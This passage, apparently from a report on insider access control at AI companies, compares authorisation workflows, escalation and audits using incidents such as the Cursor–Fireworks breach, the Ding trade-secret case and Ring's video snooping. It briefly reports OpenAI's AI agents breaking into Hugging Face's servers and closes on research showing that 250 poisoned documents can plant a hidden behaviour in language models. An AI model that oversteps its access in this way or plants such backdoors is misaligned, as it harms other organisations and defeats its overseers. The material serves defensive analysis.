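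Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its strategy. On 2 November, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which outside researchers from Cathedral Systems will work with its teams and models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). If the researchers work inside OpenAI's systems, they become insiders, and OpenAI must decide how much they can access.

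### Cursor, SpaceX and a shared key

Access rules become harder to apply when two companies work together, because each has made its own promises to customers. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to help Cursor train AI models for programming. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). The two remained separate companies until SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

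Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August. In the weeks before the launch, Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem. The Information's October article *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported the investigation that its title describes. The investigation isn't evidence that the data reached SpaceX, but it does suggest that Cursor's staff couldn't answer the question just by checking access permissions.

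Such a doubt could arise if two companies create one group for everyone working on a joint product. When an engineer at the first company shares a folder with the group so that her colleagues can use it, the second company's engineers can open it too, although nobody decided to send them the data. Even if both companies' staff should be able to read the folder, the customers may have allowed its use for running a product but not for training another company's model. Labels like those in Meta's warehouse could carry that restriction, but only if the second company's systems recognised them.

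The buyer may also want more data. On the day SpaceX announced that the purchase was complete, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Tech Brew reports that he also told SpaceX staff that Grok would train on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", including data from employees. These remarks don't show that SpaceX planned to train on the confidential files of Cursor's customers. But after an acquisition, someone has to decide whether the acquired company's files count as the buyer's information, and staff under pressure to catch up have a reason to decide that they do.

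Cursor had a separate, better-documented problem with another partner, Fireworks, which trained and ran models for it. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, describes what happened.

1. Cursor gave Fireworks an access key to a storage area that held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train on them. The storage was read-only.
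2. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the records.
3. A small number of the records contained credentials, such as passwords or access keys, that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to enter some of Cursor's online tools and reached archived source code, customer support data and summaries of some coding conversations.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users get add-ons. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

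Cursor's decision to share the records with Fireworks looks reasonable by most of the usual tests, and a committee would probably have approved it. Fireworks had a real purpose, the users' settings permitted training, and it could read the data but not change it. But the read-only limit protected only the records themselves. The old records contained credentials, which the attacker used to gain write access elsewhere, where changes could do much more harm. This happened even though fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed.

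A data owner therefore has to consider what a reader could do with a dataset as well as what it reveals. Scanning the records for credentials before sharing them might have limited the attacker to the records. A key that worked only from Fireworks' own network might have prevented the copying. If Fireworks had finished with the 2025 records, deleting the shared copy would also have helped. Cursor says it has since expanded its scanning and, when possible, restricted where credentials can be used.

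Cursor's monitoring detected the unauthorised activity. The company disabled the key, cut Fireworks off from every dataset it had shared and replaced all credentials used across its internal systems. It also shut down services "well beyond what the evidence required", which temporarily disrupted some features. As with Scale's ban on public sharing, the emergency restrictions also affected people with legitimate work to do.

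### How practice compares with the frameworks

Public frameworks recommend roughly the same controls that the stricter companies say they use. Google's Secure AI Framework calls for minimal internal access to datasets, RAND for role-based access, and New Zealand's standard for a formal process to grant, review and remove access. Scale's public links would meet none of these recommendations. OpenAI's tents meet Google's, at least for the projects they cover. Anthropic's rule that only certain staff may read consumers' chats fits both Google's and RAND's.

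But "minimise" sets no specific limit on how many people can have access. One company might let 500 researchers read user conversations because it thinks their work requires it, while another might let in 12 people who each applied. Both could say they had minimised access. The frameworks rule out carelessness like Scale's, but a company can still choose between fairly open sharing among researchers and a full authorisation workflow.

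A rule about internal access can also fail to cover suppliers. Even if Google tightly controlled which of its staff could read the Bard manuals, those controls would have made no difference once Scale put the manuals in public documents. For the rule to work, a developer has to apply it to a supplier's contractors as it does to its own staff, and treat a partner's key as an account that needs an owner, a review and an expiry date.

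Outsiders know even less about whether companies protect their data from tampering. Customers cannot tell whether a developer digitally signs every change to its ratings, as NSA and its partners recommend, or signs none of them.

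## When does tighter authorisation cost more than it saves?

An authorisation workflow does more harm than good when the work it delays or prevents is worth more than the misuse it stops. This is most likely at a small company where nearly everyone uses the data, because the workflow keeps out hardly anyone and slows down everyone else. At a large company where few people need the data, it can keep out hundreds of people while delaying only a few. AI companies don't publish figures on either the work lost or the misuse prevented. The best measurements of delay come from medical research, and the best evidence on unneeded access comes from banks.

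### What a workflow costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Dementias Platform UK, which helps researchers obtain data from long-running health studies, wants each study's access committee to answer within 28 days. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median wait of 28 days and a mean of 40, so some applicants wait much longer than most. According to *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*, Vivli, a platform for clinical trial data, takes two to three months on average to approve a request. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 30 of 80 surveyed users of dbGaP, an American repository of genetic data, received their first data within three months, and another 30 in three to four months. In *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers*, the Netherlands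 Cancer Institute tells applicants to expect four to six months in total.

Researchers sometimes wait longer for data after approval than for the approval itself. In 2020, British Columbia's health ministry approved new applications in 29 days on average, but researchers then waited 192 more days for the data, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Academic Researchers Access to Data*. Dementias Platform UK typically gives access to data it already holds within 24 hours of receiving a signed agreement. An AI company with its data in one warehouse could probably do the same. But if an engineer has to prepare each extract by hand, quicker approvals will save little time.

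These figures are hard to compare. Population Data BC's *Data Access Review Times Report* (2013) warned that centres measure waiting times from different starting points and that nobody had checked their figures with researchers. The figures also overstate the delays an AI company's staff would face, because much of the delay comes from dealings between institutions. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* describes a request to a Canadian partner that took over six months and needed approval from the country's finance ministry. Nadia already works for the company that holds the conversations, so its lawyers don't need to negotiate a contract with her for each request. She would more likely wait days or weeks than months.

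Delays in approving new uses of data that someone already has are a more relevant warning for AI companies. Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road to Hell Winds On*, describe two studies of heart disease in England. For the first, they sent 39 documents to 11 regulators, many of them more than once. They waited two and a half years for the last dataset, and the data charges came to £55,650. Permission to reuse the data, which their university already held, for the second study took another year and ten months, partly because of the pandemic. Even small changes, such as adding a researcher or extending the end date, typically took a few months. If Nadia had to seek approval again for every new question her first results raised, she would soon stop pursuing them.

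Tighter authorisation also takes up reviewers' time. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of data access committee members, found that 37% of committees require the full committee to process each request, which often means more than five people. About 17% of committees receive more than 100 requests a month. If five people each spent an hour on each of 100 requests a month, the reviews would take 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Much of this work doesn't appear in anyone's budget, since 71% of members said their job descriptions did not explicitly include it.

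Wrong refusals are harder to count than wrong approvals. An approver may lose her job if she gives access to someone who steals the data, but nobody will blame her for a discovery that a refused applicant never made. She therefore has a reason to refuse unusual requests, which may include those for the most original research, even if she approves familiar ones out of habit.

The hardest cost to see is the lost use of data when people don't request access because requesting it is a burden. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the English system discourages amendments and that researchers may give up. Someh, Wixom and Beath, writing for the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, argue that staff need regular and universal access to data to spot opportunities and experiment. Their argument is plausible, but a data owner can't use it to work out what a particular lost use was worth. A company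 could estimate this by opening a moderately sensitive dataset to some teams and not others, then comparing what the teams produced.

A burdensome workflow can also make the data less safe. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* collects stories of staff who got round the rules to do their jobs. A medical worker pasted patients' images into PowerPoint and emailed them to an outside colleague for a second opinion. At another organisation, staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. The head of security at a large American corporation reportedly began each day by working out how to evade his own group's new policies. These are anecdotes, and Sinclair and Smith acknowledge that solid data is hard to get because people don't like admitting to breaking rules. But workarounds like these put data where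 the company can't monitor it.

### A rule for comparing costs and savings

A simple calculation can show when restriction is worth its cost. It uses six quantities:

- N is the number of staff.
- s is the share of them who need the data.
- p is the chance that a person with access misuses it in a given year.
- L is the loss from each misuse.
- c is the yearly cost of the workflow for each approved user.
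- F is its fixed yearly cost, such as software and the people who run it.

Under open internal sharing, all N people have access, so the expected yearly loss is NpL. Under a workflow that approves only those who need the data, sN people have access, and the expected loss falls to sNpL. The workflow therefore prevents losses of N(1 − s)pL. It costs sNc for the approved users, plus F. Restriction pays if the savings exceed the costs:

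**N[(1 − s)pL − sc] > F**

The following figures are invented. Suppose that one person in 1,000 misuses the data each year (p = 0.001) and that each misuse costs $20 million. Giving one more person access then adds $20,000 a year in expected losses. Suppose also that each approved user makes 12 requests a year, waits two days for each and loses half the waiting time. At $1,500 a day, the yearly cost of waiting per approved user, c, is $18,000. Let F be $300,000.

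| Staff | Share who need the data | Yearly gain before fixed cost | Yearly gain after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | −$208,000 | −$508,000 |
| 20 | 5% | $362,000 | $62,000 |
| 35 | 30% | $301,000 | $1,000 |
| 500 | 80% | −$5.2 million | −$5.5 million |
| 500 | 5% | $9.05 million | $8.75 million |

At the 20-person company where 80% need the data, the authorisation workflow saves $80,000 by keeping out four people but costs $288,000 by delaying the other 16. At the 500-person company where 5% need the data, it keeps out 475 people and delays 25. If 30% of staff need the data, the workflow breaks even at a company size of about 35 people.

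Because N is outside the square brackets, a bigger company loses more when the bracketed amount is negative. With these figures, that happens whenever more than about 53% of staff need the data. Size also matters indirectly, through s and F. In a small company, the same few people collect the data, train the model and test it, so s is high. A larger company has lawyers, salespeople and specialists who never need the data, and it can spread the fixed cost, F, over more people.

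The proportion of staff who need access also differs between datasets. At a 20-person company, 16 people might need the training tasks, but only one might need the records of dangerous-capability tests. That company should share the tasks openly and restrict the records.

### Changing the assumptions

The rule is only as good as its inputs, and some of them make a large difference.

The calculation assumes that people who need the data and people who don't are equally likely to misuse it. People without a need may be less likely to, since a salesperson, for example, may not know that a dataset of training tasks exists, or what to do with it. If they were only a tenth as likely to misuse it, the 500-person company's gain after fixed costs would fall from $8.75 million to $200,000, and restriction would lose money at a company of any size where 30% of staff need the data. A workflow may also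 make approved users more careful, since an auditor can compare what they did with what they said they would do. If it halved their misuse, the 20-person company in the table's first row would lose $48,000 before fixed costs, instead of $208,000.

The rule also counts every misuse as a new loss. This is reasonable for snooping, where each incident may hurt a different user. But if a competitor already has a company's held-out test set, a second leak of the same questions does little more damage. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 30% of them need the data, and the first leak each year costs $20 million while later ones cost nothing. The chance of at least one leak is about 99% if all 5,000 people have access and 78% if only the 1,500 approved people do. The workflow therefore prevents $4.3 million in expected losses but costs $27 million in waiting. Under the original rule, it would have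 shown a gain of $43 million before fixed costs.

If only 5% of that company's staff need the data, the chance of a leak falls to 22%, and restricting access becomes worthwhile again. When a single leak is enough to lose the secret, an access list of 250 names may be worth keeping, but a list of 1,500 offers little protection.

A company can also lower c by making approval last for a year. Each user then makes one two-day request instead of 12, and the cost falls from $18,000 to $1,500 per user. At that cost, the workflow saves money before fixed costs unless more than 93% of staff need the data. The 20-person company with 80% need would save $56,000, which would not cover a $300,000 system but might cover a shared list of names that one person checks each month. If each of the 12 requests instead took 28 days (about 20 working days), as is typical at Dementias Platform UK, the cost would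 rise to $180,000 per user. Restriction would then save money only if fewer than 10% of staff needed the data.

F isn't really fixed, because access rules need more upkeep as an organisation grows. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a field study by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues presented in 2007, describes a large retail bank that created 11,000 roles to control access to nearly 22,000 applications. A team spent two years on this, and the bank expected that reviewing the roles afterwards would take significant work. At another firm, a team estimated that it would need far more simple roles than it had employees.

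The rule leaves out uses that nobody requests access for. If 50 people at the 500-person company would each have found something worth $175,000 by browsing the data, losing those discoveries would cancel the whole $8.75 million gain. Discoveries worth that much may be unlikely in billing records, but they are more plausible in data that could improve a model with many paying customers.

Finally, L should include losses that fall on other people. If a stranger reads a user's messages about an illness, most of the harm falls on the user. If someone leaks instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, the harm may fall on the public. A company that counts only its own legal bills and lost sales will restrict access too little. Averages can also mislead when the loss is very large. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 billion adds the same $20,000 to the expected loss as a one-in-1,000 chance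 of losing $20 million, but the larger loss might bankrupt the company, so the company should give that risk more weight than the rule does.

### How many people have access they don't need?

The list of approved people tends to grow, although the rule assumes that a workflow limits access to those who currently need it. Sinclair and colleagues found that departments often set up a new colleague's access by copying the permissions of whoever had the most. M. Eric Johnson, a business professor then at Dartmouth College, co-wrote the field study. According to Schneier's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009), Johnson could predict how long people had worked at large, formal organisations from how much access they had.

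The evidence for the best-known over-entitlement figure, 50 to 90% of employees, is weaker than it looks. *A Longer Leash*, Tuck School of Business' account of Johnson's research, reports it as the finding of a 2008 study of an investment bank. Schneier gives it as Johnson's estimate for large organisations in general. The figure probably comes from the bank field study. People at the banks told the researchers of examples in which 50 to 90% of those with access to a *particular data store* also had old access to information they no longer needed. The researchers didn't measure this themselves, and the examples don't show that most employees of any bank were over-entitled.

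The same study has better evidence from one investment bank's review of who could use its financial reporting systems. The review cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50%. Employees voluntarily gave up 15% of their access to applications before their managers looked at the lists. That suggests they had much more access than they needed, but some also gave up applications they did need, because they didn't recognise the names or didn't realise that one program depended on another.

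TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* reports the software company CloudEagle's finding that half of enterprise staff have excessive privileges and that 48% of former staff still have login details months after leaving. CloudEagle has a commercial interest in the problem, so these figures call for some caution.

When staff keep access they no longer need, an authorisation workflow saves less but costs just as much. Suppose 30% of staff need the data and another 30% still have access from earlier work. The workflow then keeps out only 40% of staff, and with the original invented figures, the break-even size rises from 35 people to 116. Expiry dates would lower the break-even size, though each renewal adds to the time staff spend waiting.

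Reviewing permissions by hand is difficult at a large company because who should have access keeps changing. During a few months of the bank's review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 organisational changes. The reviewers finished only because they worked from a snapshot and updated it a few times. An AI company that moves researchers between projects every few weeks would have the same difficulty.

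### Escalation instead of approval

The bank research led Johnson to look for an alternative to checking every permission in advance. He and Xia Zhao, an information systems researcher, developed a model that makes escalation part of everyday work. In escalation, users grant themselves access, as hospitals allow in emergencies. Johnson's group presented a version in June 2008, according to Tuck School of Business' *Information Risk in Data-Oriented Enterprises*. The journal version followed two years later.

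Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, use game theory to model data access in a company. The company wants employees to use data only when doing so earns money. Employees care about their own rewards and penalties, and they often know more than a manager about whether a particular dataset would help. The company therefore gives each employee a basic level of access and lets them escalate to get more. It later audits escalations, penalises misuse and rewards good use.

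Auditing access afterwards can work better than prior approval because an auditor can look at what the person did instead of relying on what they said they would do. Nadia's form requesting access to conversations about anxiety would look the same whether or not she was honest, but her searches would reveal more. Auditing can also take less time, because the company can check a sample of escalations instead of reading every request, and honest employees don't have to wait.

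The penalties deter a self-interested employee only if:

**chance of detection × penalty > private gain from misuse**

Suppose, again with invented figures, that reading a neighbour's conversations is worth $100 to a nosy employee. If an audit would catch her one time in 20, a penalty of more than $2,000, such as withholding part of a bonus, should deter her. If it would catch her only one time in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million. At the Norwegian hospitals, where finding a snoop was almost a matter of chance, it would have been hard to impose a large enough penalty.

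A company can't solve this just by raising the penalty, because auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly punish 1% of honest escalations, a $2,000 penalty costs an honest employee $20 on average each time she escalates. Most of the benefit of her research goes to the company, so she may decide the risk isn't worth it. Rewards for good use and small penalties for small offences help offset this. Intel issued "speeding tickets" to employees who broke its access rules, and Schneier argues that a good system should tolerate some violations by people trying to do their jobs.

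In the model, a company can use escalation to control both over-entitlement and the lack of access people need. The model also implies that a company can sometimes profit from giving staff more access than they require, because this can reduce the cost of control. These results follow from assumptions about how employees respond to incentives and don't show that a real company achieved them.

The cost rule gives a rough idea of how effective the audits would need to be. Under the earlier invented figures, in a company of 100 people where 30% need the data, open sharing without audits costs $2 million a year in expected losses. A workflow costs $1.44 million, including the remaining misuse, the waiting and the fixed cost. Suppose escalation has the same fixed cost, but auditing costs $2,000 for each of the 30 people who use the data. Because all 100 people can still take access, escalation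 is cheaper than the workflow only if the audits and penalties prevent at least 46% of misuse.

### When escalation fails

Zhao and Johnson advise against using escalation for a company's most sensitive information, according to the Tuck School of Business. If an employee copies instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, the company can punish them after an audit a week later, but it can't get the instructions back. Escalation suits data whose misuse does limited or reversible harm. An AI company might use it for training tasks, for example, as long as staff can read them but not change them. An employee with write access could corrupt a task that goes into a training run before the audit. The company could restore the file from a backup but might have to repeat the training.

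Auditing works less well for user conversations than for training tasks, even when no single conversation is very damaging, because an auditor would often struggle to tell research from idle reading. The company could make misuse easier to detect by asking people to record a purpose when they escalate their access, which takes a minute rather than two days for approval.

*Access management via audit?* (Sampemane, 2018), a set of slides by a Google engineer, suggests managing access through audits where policy is too hard to specify in advance, in emergencies, and where there is "recourse". Recourse means that the organisation can do something about misuse afterwards, as it can with an employee who wants to keep her job but not with an outsider who has stolen her password. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) therefore argues that nobody should have standing access, even for emergencies, and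 that several people should approve each emergency request. It cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used an account with elevated access. Requiring several approvers would make such an attack harder but would also bring back the delay that escalation avoids.

Escalation doesn't prevent accidents very well either, because someone who uploads a test set to the wrong folder isn't weighing a private gain against a penalty. A possible audit may make her more careful, but blocking the upload would protect the data better.

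The model works worst for a person who is about to leave. Blocki, Christin and colleagues model audits and punishments as a repeated game between an organisation and an insider, which fits an employee who expects to stay for years. An employee who has accepted a job elsewhere has few rounds left to play, and most of her employer's penalties, such as a smaller bonus, a missed promotion or dismissal, depend on her staying. The employer can still sue her. If a dataset would be worth $200,000 to her in the new job and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter her.

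When an employee resigns, the company can end her right to escalate and check what she opened over the previous few months. But she chooses when to resign, and may take the data first. If a competitor would pay a lot for the data, the company needs to limit what she can reach or copy before it knows she is leaving.

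## Which insider harms does each regime prevent, and which does it leave?

An authorisation workflow mostly stops insiders who have no work reason to see a dataset. It does much less to stop people whose jobs require the data, because the data owner would approve their requests. This is a serious limit, since in the best-documented cases, the insiders who stole or snooped on data usually had legitimate access to it.

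| Harm | What open sharing permits | What a workflow blocks | What gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copying by anyone on the staff | Copying by people who don't need the data | Copying by approved users |
| Disclosure on principle | Any worried employee can find evidence and pass it on | Disclosure by people outside the project | Disclosure by people inside it |
| Snooping on users | Anyone can look up a neighbour or former partner | Look-ups by staff who don't work with user data | Look-ups that resemble the person's normal work |
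| Tampering with training data | Changes by anyone, unless the data is read-only | Changes by people without approved write access | Bad edits by approved editors and false ratings by raters |
| Accidental exposure | Mistakes by anyone who can copy the data | Mistakes by people who never get it | Mistakes by approved users and administrators |

### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account over about a year. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on 29 January 2026 on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. It was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

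Ding took documents describing Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Although he didn't take datasets, the case is still a useful guide to the theft of small ones, because a held-out test set or a set of safety-testing records may be no larger than his documents. A full training set would be much harder to steal this way because the upload would be enormous.

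Google had hired Ding in 2019. He began copying in about May 2022, when he was also starting to look for work in China. He copied the material into Apple's Notes app and saved it as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). By June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He stopped uploading in about April 2023, and by then he was acting as chief executive of an AI company he was founding in China. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December and resigned less than two weeks later.

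Google doesn't seem to have caught him through its access logs. In late 2023 it learned that he had given a public presentation about his startup to potential investors in China, and it locked him out of its network. Prosecutors said he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China, which made the building's entry records misleading too.

Ding seems to have been able to open the documents with his ordinary work account. None of the 14 counts was for breaking into a computer, and a senior Justice Department official said that he had "abused his privileged access". His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. They argued that Google therefore hadn't taken the reasonable measures the law requires to protect a trade secret. The jury convicted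 him on every count after three hours of deliberation. The 160,000 figure comes from the defence and doesn't apply to every document, but it suggests that Google shared much of this material very openly.

Prior approval would probably have reduced the theft without stopping it. A data owner would have approved Ding's requests for the material his own work required, and he could have copied it the same way he did. But the documents covered several specialisms, from chip design to networking. He would have had trouble explaining why one software engineer needed them all, unless he invented a plausible purpose for each. Prosecutors said the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. A partial set might have been worth much less to him and his investors.

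Better monitoring of uploads might have caught him under either regime, because uploading company documents to a personal account was unusual. A check for sudden bulk downloads would have missed him if he spread the copying evenly, since 2,000 pages in a year is about eight per working day, no more than many engineers read. Google could have blocked or questioned the uploads without requiring staff to apply for access to documents.

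Ding's use of his own access is typical of people who steal from their employers. The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has a large collection of insider cases, and in its studies of stolen intellectual property, most of the thieves had authorised access to what they took. More than half took at least some of it within a month of leaving. These figures may overstate how often thieves wait until they are about to leave, because they cover only discovered cases and employers look hardest at people who have just resigned.

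Ding finished uploading about eight months before he resigned, so a review of what he had opened in his last month or two would have missed the uploads. To catch someone like him, a company has to keep its logs for at least a year and search all of them when an employee leaves.

### Two allegations of theft at OpenAI

OpenAI has described a case closer to CERT's usual pattern. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reported on an October court filing in which OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. He had come from Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned. OpenAI says he sent some of the files, which include images of the device and manufacturing data, just after midnight on his last day. The company also says he later presented OpenAI's product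 plans to senior leaders at Apple.

Apple denies this. It says it has rules against new staff using confidential data from earlier jobs, that it found no OpenAI files on its servers, and that the phone numbers OpenAI supplied didn't match the employee's work number. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, because Apple had sued OpenAI in July over hardware secrets that Apple says its former staff took.

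If OpenAI's account is right, an authorisation workflow would have helped only if the employee didn't need the files, because someone working on the device would have had approval to see them. OpenAI could have done more by limiting his access to the essentials once it knew he was leaving, and by blocking transfers to personal accounts.

The other allegation concerns eavesdropping. In October, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors say that he was not authorised to enter the room and that a camera recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

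Alfozan is presumed innocent, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was days from fleeing to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers dispute this, saying he bought his family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged planting, for a trip during his paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). He later left custody on a $1 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked a judge to revoke his release (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

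The alleged preparations are more relevant to data access than the recorder is. Prosecutors say Alfozan used AI tools to look up OpenAI's building addresses, the size of its meeting rooms and its leaders' calendars, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026). A court filing also says he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to find out which officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers, as reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story.

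Few companies would make staff apply to see a room's capacity or a colleague's free hours, because people need these facts to arrange meetings. Each fact is harmless by itself, but a search tool that draws on everything an employee can open will combine such facts in seconds. Broad access is therefore riskier than it was when people had to find each document themselves.

OpenAI kept most of its source code in one shared store, and anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people who spoke to Reuters. The store was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its model weights.

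In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers quoted after the arrest said the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would do more to protect files than to stop someone from planting a recorder. The conference room was already off limits to Alfozan, and if the charge is true, he got in anyway. Tighter control of documents could make a hidden microphone more attractive, since a spy who can't read about a project has more reason to listen to the people who can.

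How much Alfozan took, if anything, is unclear. In October, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. In late November, prosecutors said that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Both statements could be true, because a company has many confidential files outside those three categories. Under either regime, someone who can read a document on a screen can photograph it, and the log will record only that they opened it.

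### Disclosure on principle

Some insiders pass on information because they believe outsiders ought to have it, which isn't always harmful. An employee who reveals that a company has hidden a dangerous test result may do the public a service while breaking a duty of confidentiality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over alleged leaks, later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

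It can also be hard to tell disclosure from ordinary work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers and a programme manager over sensitive information. They allegedly gave details of how OpenAI's systems are built to an outside group that tests AI models. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the allegation to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

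All three deny wrongdoing, and their accounts differ. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had asked METR to audit an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

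Balesni worked with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. The three staff say in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR, but it has not said publicly which rule each person broke.

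An authorisation workflow governs who may read data, so it would not have settled this dispute about who may pass information on. Korbak needed detailed knowledge of the incident to help an auditor, so under either regime he would have had it and would have had to judge what to tell METR. A company can make that judgement easier by writing down in advance what each contact may share with a named outside group. If the contact then shares something else, both sides can check the document.

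Penalties also work poorly here, because someone who thinks that silence could get people killed isn't acting for private gain and may accept dismissal. Restricting the data does prevent disclosure by people who never learn of the problem, but it protects a company's misconduct as effectively as its legitimate secrets.

Wang's account concerns a different weakness, over-entitlement. She says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. If she is right, an expiry date on the original permission would have removed her access without anyone having to act on her request.

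### Snooping on users

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of home security cameras. According to the complaint, before July 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it.

The FTC said that a Ring employee watched thousands of videos from at least 81 women over about three months in 2017. He looked for cameras with names that suggested a bedroom or bathroom. Ring's systems didn't catch him, but a female colleague noticed and told her supervisor. The supervisor at first dismissed her report, saying it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. He took it further only after noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed some of the man's activity and fired him. Ring could not say how many other employees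 had done the same, because it had not been monitoring access properly.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case. It disputed the FTC's allegations and said it had fixed the problems years before the inquiry began.

A workflow would have kept most of Ring's staff away from the videos. It would have restrained this engineer only if it had also limited which videos he could open, because his supervisor thought heavy viewing was part of the job. Ring later required the customer's consent before most staff could watch a video. That works well for customer support, where one customer has asked for help with one camera. It is much less practical for research on conversations, because Nadia can't ask 5,000 chatbot users for individual consent before she knows which conversations she needs.

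AI companies should expect similar behaviour, since a chat about an affair or an illness may interest a snoop as much as a video would. An authorisation workflow can keep out a salesperson who wants to read his former girlfriend's chats. An abuse investigator with the same motive is harder to stop, because her job involves reading strangers' conversations. The company can limit her to the conversations assigned to her and remove her ability to search for users by name. Someone can then review the rare cases when she needs a name search.

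Snoops may also act on someone else's behalf. US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees in a plot to access users' private information and pass it to Saudi officials, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. An employee working for a government is more dangerous than a curious one, because the government can tell them whom to look up and help them prepare a cover story. Counting look-ups may miss such an employee, since the government may want only a handful of dissidents' accounts. Requiring a case number that matches the account would stop more of these look-ups.

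### Tampering with training data

A company can share datasets openly without allowing any tampering if it restricts write access separately. A company that concentrates on who may read its training data could make that data less safe if each approval to read also gives permission to edit.

A very small number of edits to training data can change how a model behaves. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 altered documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every model tested. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters (weights), took no more altered documents than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much data. The behaviour was simple and harmless, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much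 larger models or more dangerous behaviour.

This finding suggests that random checks are weak. As an invented example, suppose someone has altered 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million, and reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random. The reviewers would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one altered document, and they might not recognise it.

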